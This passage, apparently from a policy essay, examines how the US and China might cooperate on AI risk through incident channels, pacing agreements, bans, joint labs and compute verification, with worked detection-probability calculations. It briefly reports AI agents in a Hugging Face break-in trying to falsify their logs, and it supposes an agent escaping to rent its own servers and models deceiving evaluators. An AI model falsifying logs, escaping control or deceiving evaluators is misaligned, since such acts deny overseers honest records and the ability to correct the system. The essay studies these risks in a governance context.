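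Chernobyl, which the paper mentions only briefly, is better evidence for its main claim. Even during the Cold War, countries agreed on the early notification convention within five months of the accident, through an existing institution. But the harm was very uneven and the blame clearly fell on the Soviet Union, so equal harm may matter less than the paper suggests. It may matter more that the convention required little, since a duty to warn others is a much smaller burden on a government than a limit on its industry.

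The paper also gives an example of success without a sudden crisis. American officials drafted an amendment to phase out certain refrigeration gases years before other countries agreed to it in 2016. The United States and China likewise agreed on their AI incident channel in September 2026 without a catastrophe, although the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier may have helped. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited cooperation of this kind is possible and are pessimistic only about binding global rules.

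An AI disaster could easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. If an American company's AI agent blacked out a Chinese city, China would suffer, the United States would get the blame, and officials might argue for months about whether it was an accident. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, countries might have no later chance to negotiate.

Preparing still makes sense, because most of what Chatham House recommends would be useful even without a crisis. The most valuable addition would be an agreed way to investigate what happened. Arguments over the origin of COVID-19 did much to prevent cooperation, and an AI agent that falsifies its logs, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do, would make such arguments worse. Governments could decide in advance which institutes would examine the evidence, what a company would have to hand over, and how soon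 the investigators would publish their findings. The institute network has the expertise for this, but China would have little reason to accept its findings unless Chinese investigators took part.

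## Agreements to limit or pace AI, and how they would be checked

Warnings, shared tests and joint investigations leave every country free to develop AI as fast as it likes. Other proposals would have countries limit what they build, or give them a reason to stop. To rely on any of these proposals, a government needs information about its rivals that it can't get from their statements.

### Pacing

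On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They asked for the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

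In a September essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. Anthropic had already said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

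A pacing agreement depends on knowing how capable unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* points out that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no Chinese rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. Official Chinese guidance does name some of the same dangers, including models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators.

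Trump objected to the proposal, saying a slowdown would let China catch up. China's foreign ministry also objected, and the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Insider, a Russian news site.

Before the essay appeared, China's state broadcaster had set two conditions for talks: that the two countries distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and that the United States first show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, citing an Illinois law that requires independent audits. That assessment is generous, since the audits don't begin until 2028 and the federal government's testing framework is secret.

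In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also support the Global Times' account of the deal's purpose.

The United States may be able to start slowing down AI development without China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes the same effect. In it, a leader that is six months ahead and stops completely stays ahead for 12 months, because the follower has to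 make more and more of its own discoveries. The follower then overtakes, so a longer pause needs an agreement. Gan took both the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions.

Critics also say that limits would mainly protect the companies already in front. This criticism has some merit, because OpenAI helped shape the wording of the open letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and a rule that froze every developer in place would preserve its position. The rule could instead bind only developers near the frontier and let others catch up, as the leader does in the Fudenberg–Koh model of pacing. It is unclear whether American companies would still support it.

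### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Roussel and colleagues report a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their model suggests when a state would want a ban out of self-interest, but that state would still need to know whether others were complying.

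*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such a ban. It would control AI chips and restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why controlling chips would not be enough. About half of the new methods behind the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small, and better methods would gradually let smaller clusters do what only large ones can do now.

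Research is easier to police than this suggests, for two reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. But AI systems already do a growing share of the research, and copying a model is much easier than recruiting a scientist.

A ban also needs terms for how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. START had a 15-year term that could be extended five years at a time, and a country could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A ban that lasts until scientists agree has no end date. A government that doubts scientists will ever agree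 has a reason to prepare in secret, and would need to know what evidence would satisfy the other governments.

### A joint laboratory

Countries could also build the most advanced AI together and stop building it separately. Members would then see its progress directly instead of guessing from public releases.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) offers some support for pooling resources. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one developer receives a large enough subsidy, it can win the race and still spend heavily on safety, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. But a small subsidy can raise the risk by making the race closer.

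If the members of a joint laboratory kept strong programmes at home, each would need to know that no other was running a secret project, as it would under a ban. Each would also worry that scientists could take the laboratory's methods home. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a global AI project among the developments that could end a limit. Having a limit first makes sense, because countries would already have a system for finding secret projects when the laboratory opened.

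### Technology in return for leaving the race

The leader in AI could offer a laggard some of its technology if the laggard stops competing. Stafford and Trager studied this bargain in 2022, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, they found that the leader has an incentive to make the offer if the two are not too close in capability.

The condition makes sense if the laggard might break its promise. A country far behind gives up little by leaving the race, and the technology it receives won't make it a serious rival. But a close competitor would want more in return, and might use what it got to overtake the leader.

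The leader therefore needs to know how far behind the laggard is, and later whether it has stopped. Nobody knows whether six or seven months is a large enough lead for the United States to make China such an offer. Giving the laggard access to its models would be safer for the leader than sharing the methods for making them, because it could withdraw access if the laggard started again. But this would make the laggard more dependent on the leader, so Chinese leaders would probably refuse. The bargain looks more promising for countries further behind, such as India or South Korea.

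### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries could deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes the idea as a way to sustain US–China cooperation by threatening to disable or destroy a rival's data centres. The threat requires no treaty or inspectors. Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the UAE showed that data centres are vulnerable.

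But a government would have to know where its rival's important data centres are and when a project had become dangerous enough to attack. It would look like the aggressor if it attacked too early and would achieve nothing if it attacked too late. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of AI capability are imprecise and frequently wrong, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a project had become that dangerous. A government might also not know that a cyberattack had damaged its systems, and could then enter a confrontation overestimating its own strength.

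Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some role for carefully designed deterrence, but they count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. Threats of sabotage also give every country a reason to put its data centres underground or spread them out, which would make any later agreement harder to check. Once countries accept sabotage as a tool, a government whose AI system fails badly has to consider whether a rival caused the failure.

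### What each kind of checking can detect

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. The second part is likely to fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips becomes impossible as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, while monitoring known chips remains feasible.

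| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and training runs | False claims, when other evidence contradicts them | Anything a country leaves out | Needs agreed rules but no new technology |
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | New chips that go to undeclared sites | Chips sold before the counting began | Feasible now, because few firms make the key parts |
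| Satellites | Large data centres, from their cooling equipment and heat | Many sites below about 10 megawatts, and what any chip is doing | Available now |
| Power monitoring | Sites that use as much electricity as a small city | Small sites, and those with hidden generators | Mostly available; governments would have to share data |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips and false records at a known site | Sites that inspectors don't know about or can't enter | Long used for nuclear and chemical agreements |
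| Devices attached to chips, such as power meters and network taps | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Chips without the devices | Unsolved technical problems, though some could fit existing chips |
| Records from the chips themselves | What a chip has run, in the most detail | Work on old or tampered chips | Unsolved security problems; may require new chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |

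Existing chips are the largest gap in verification. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI's search for large data centres found sites holding only 15% of the chips. New chips are easier to track because making them requires ASML's machines and fast memory that only three firms make.

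A country could keep satellites from reliably detecting its chips by spreading them across many small sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If they were split among twenty sites, each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6.5 megawatts. The chips would then have to work together over long distances, which is one reason Scher suggests that an agreement might also ban research into decentralized training.

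*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could hide computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. The ships laying the power cables would be a good clue that the site existed. An ordinary industrial building is a more likely hiding place, because equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and people going in and out don't attract attention.

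Records from chips would show things that satellites can't, such as whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Baker and colleagues warned in July 2025 that countries could probably get round the chips' records and the devices attached to them until researchers made substantial progress. They were more confident about whistleblowers and interviews, which need no new technology. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who blows the whistle on a secret military project risks much more than a banker does, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

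Inspection rights can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no country has ever demanded one.

Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of catching a violation, there is a 49% chance that at least one will catch it. That chance would be lower if the same few officials could both mislead the inspectors and silence the staff.

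### When checking is good enough

Checking doesn't have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a country gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if the others catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating then brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*G* and an expected loss of *pL*. The country complies when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

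If *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, the chance of detection must be above one third:

| Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Expected loss | Does the country comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4 | No |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | Yes |

The more a country values a secret lead, the more likely detection must be to deter it. Detection must be more than 75% likely if the country values the lead at 60, and more than 90% likely if it values the lead at 180. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance is therefore much harder to deter than one that expects a commercial advantage.

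Gan applies the same reasoning in a model of a pause between two countries. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the other country must catch cheating at least 32% of the time to make it unprofitable. At that detection rate, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, so the pause is safe only if governments calculate correctly.

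The threatened loss must also be believable. In Gan's model, the other country punishes cheating by starting to race again. If an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as it does in the scenario behind the model, the honest country would rather keep waiting than race. *L* is then close to zero, and no amount of monitoring will deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

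A pause in AI development also becomes harder to enforce over time, because computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it needs only 5.7 months, so inspectors have less than half as long to detect the cheating and need twice as much monitoring to be equally effective.

In Gan's main example, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

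Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. But the time to respond will shrink in any pause that lets countries keep adding chips. Limiting new chips would slow the shrinking. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they did, would also slow it by making the pause more valuable. In the main example, this requirement adds more than six months.

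### Secrecy and larger groups

Secrecy makes the compliance condition harder to meet because a country that cheats will do so where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 40% of violations at the sites they can visit but only 10% at a closed military base. A country that wanted to cheat would use the base, where, with *G* at 10 and *L* at 20, its expected gain would be 9 and its expected loss 2.

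Governments have legitimate reasons for keeping inspectors out. An inspector might steal a model or learn how a military network is defended. Some arms control scholars think agreements are rare because the openness that would prove compliance also exposes a country to attack. Methods that reveal only whether a country has complied would help, but they are among the least developed verification methods.

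Secrecy also hides the size of *G*. If a company has an unreleased model that could greatly speed up research, its government has more to gain from cheating than other governments realize, so those governments may accept too little monitoring.

In a larger group, the condition has to hold for every country that could race, including the one with the most to gain or the best places to hide. A fixed number of inspectors also has to cover more countries. Suppose they have a 40% chance of catching cheating in each of two countries. If they detect cheating at random, at a rate proportional to the number of inspectors per country, the same staff spread across ten countries would have only about a 10% chance in each.

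Closely matched countries are the hardest to deter. In Gan's model, if the follower has as much computing power as the leader and makes all its own discoveries, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A group with several countries at the frontier would have many such pairs.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could help check an agreement by reporting where chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips go, which would make a violation by any member more likely to be detected. An agreement could therefore need many members even if it limited only the few countries near the frontier.

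### Sorting out doubtful findings

Most evidence of cheating will be ambiguous. A satellite might detect a new building that gives off a lot of heat and uses as much electricity as a large data centre. The building could be a secret data centre or an aluminium smelter.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating in a given year. Monitoring raises an alarm for 40% of countries that are cheating, but also for 5% of countries that are complying. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the country is cheating is about 30%. If the other countries ended the agreement in response, they would usually be punishing a country that had complied.

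False alarms also add up. If each country has a 5% chance of causing one each year, the chance of at least one during a five-year pause is 40% with two countries and 92% with ten. A large agreement that ended at the first alarm would almost certainly fail even if every country complied.

Countries that suspect a building violates the agreement can use a communication channel to ask about it before they act. An explanation alone is weak evidence, since a cheating country would also say that the building was a smelter. But the suspected country could let someone visit, or show its contracts for ore. Suppose such a check clears 90% of innocent countries and only 10% of cheating ones. If the chance of cheating was about 30% before the check, a failed check would raise it to 79%, giving the other countries a much better reason to act.

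Governments should ask their first questions in private, as the Americans and Soviets did in their naval reviews, so that the other side can admit a mistake, such as a company's failure to declare some chips. Asking privately is also a smaller step than demanding a formal inspection, which may be why no country has ever used its right to demand one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A country that is cheating could use the same channel to stall. In Gan's model, the agreement lasts about 15 months instead of 19 if the honest country needs one month to respond after a discovery, and 11 months if it needs two. Time spent arguing about a satellite picture would also shorten the agreement. An agreement could therefore set a deadline for answering and treat silence after it as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already face this problem, and that a refusal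 to cooperate can be grounds for presuming the worst.

The US–China incident channel has no such role now, since the two countries have not agreed on any limit. If they do, it may be hard to tell incidents from violations. An AI agent that escaped and rented its own servers could look from the outside like a secret government project. Godek and Elmgren propose a review of past incidents, which would give officials practice in comparing logs and asking awkward questions before an agreement depended on the answers.
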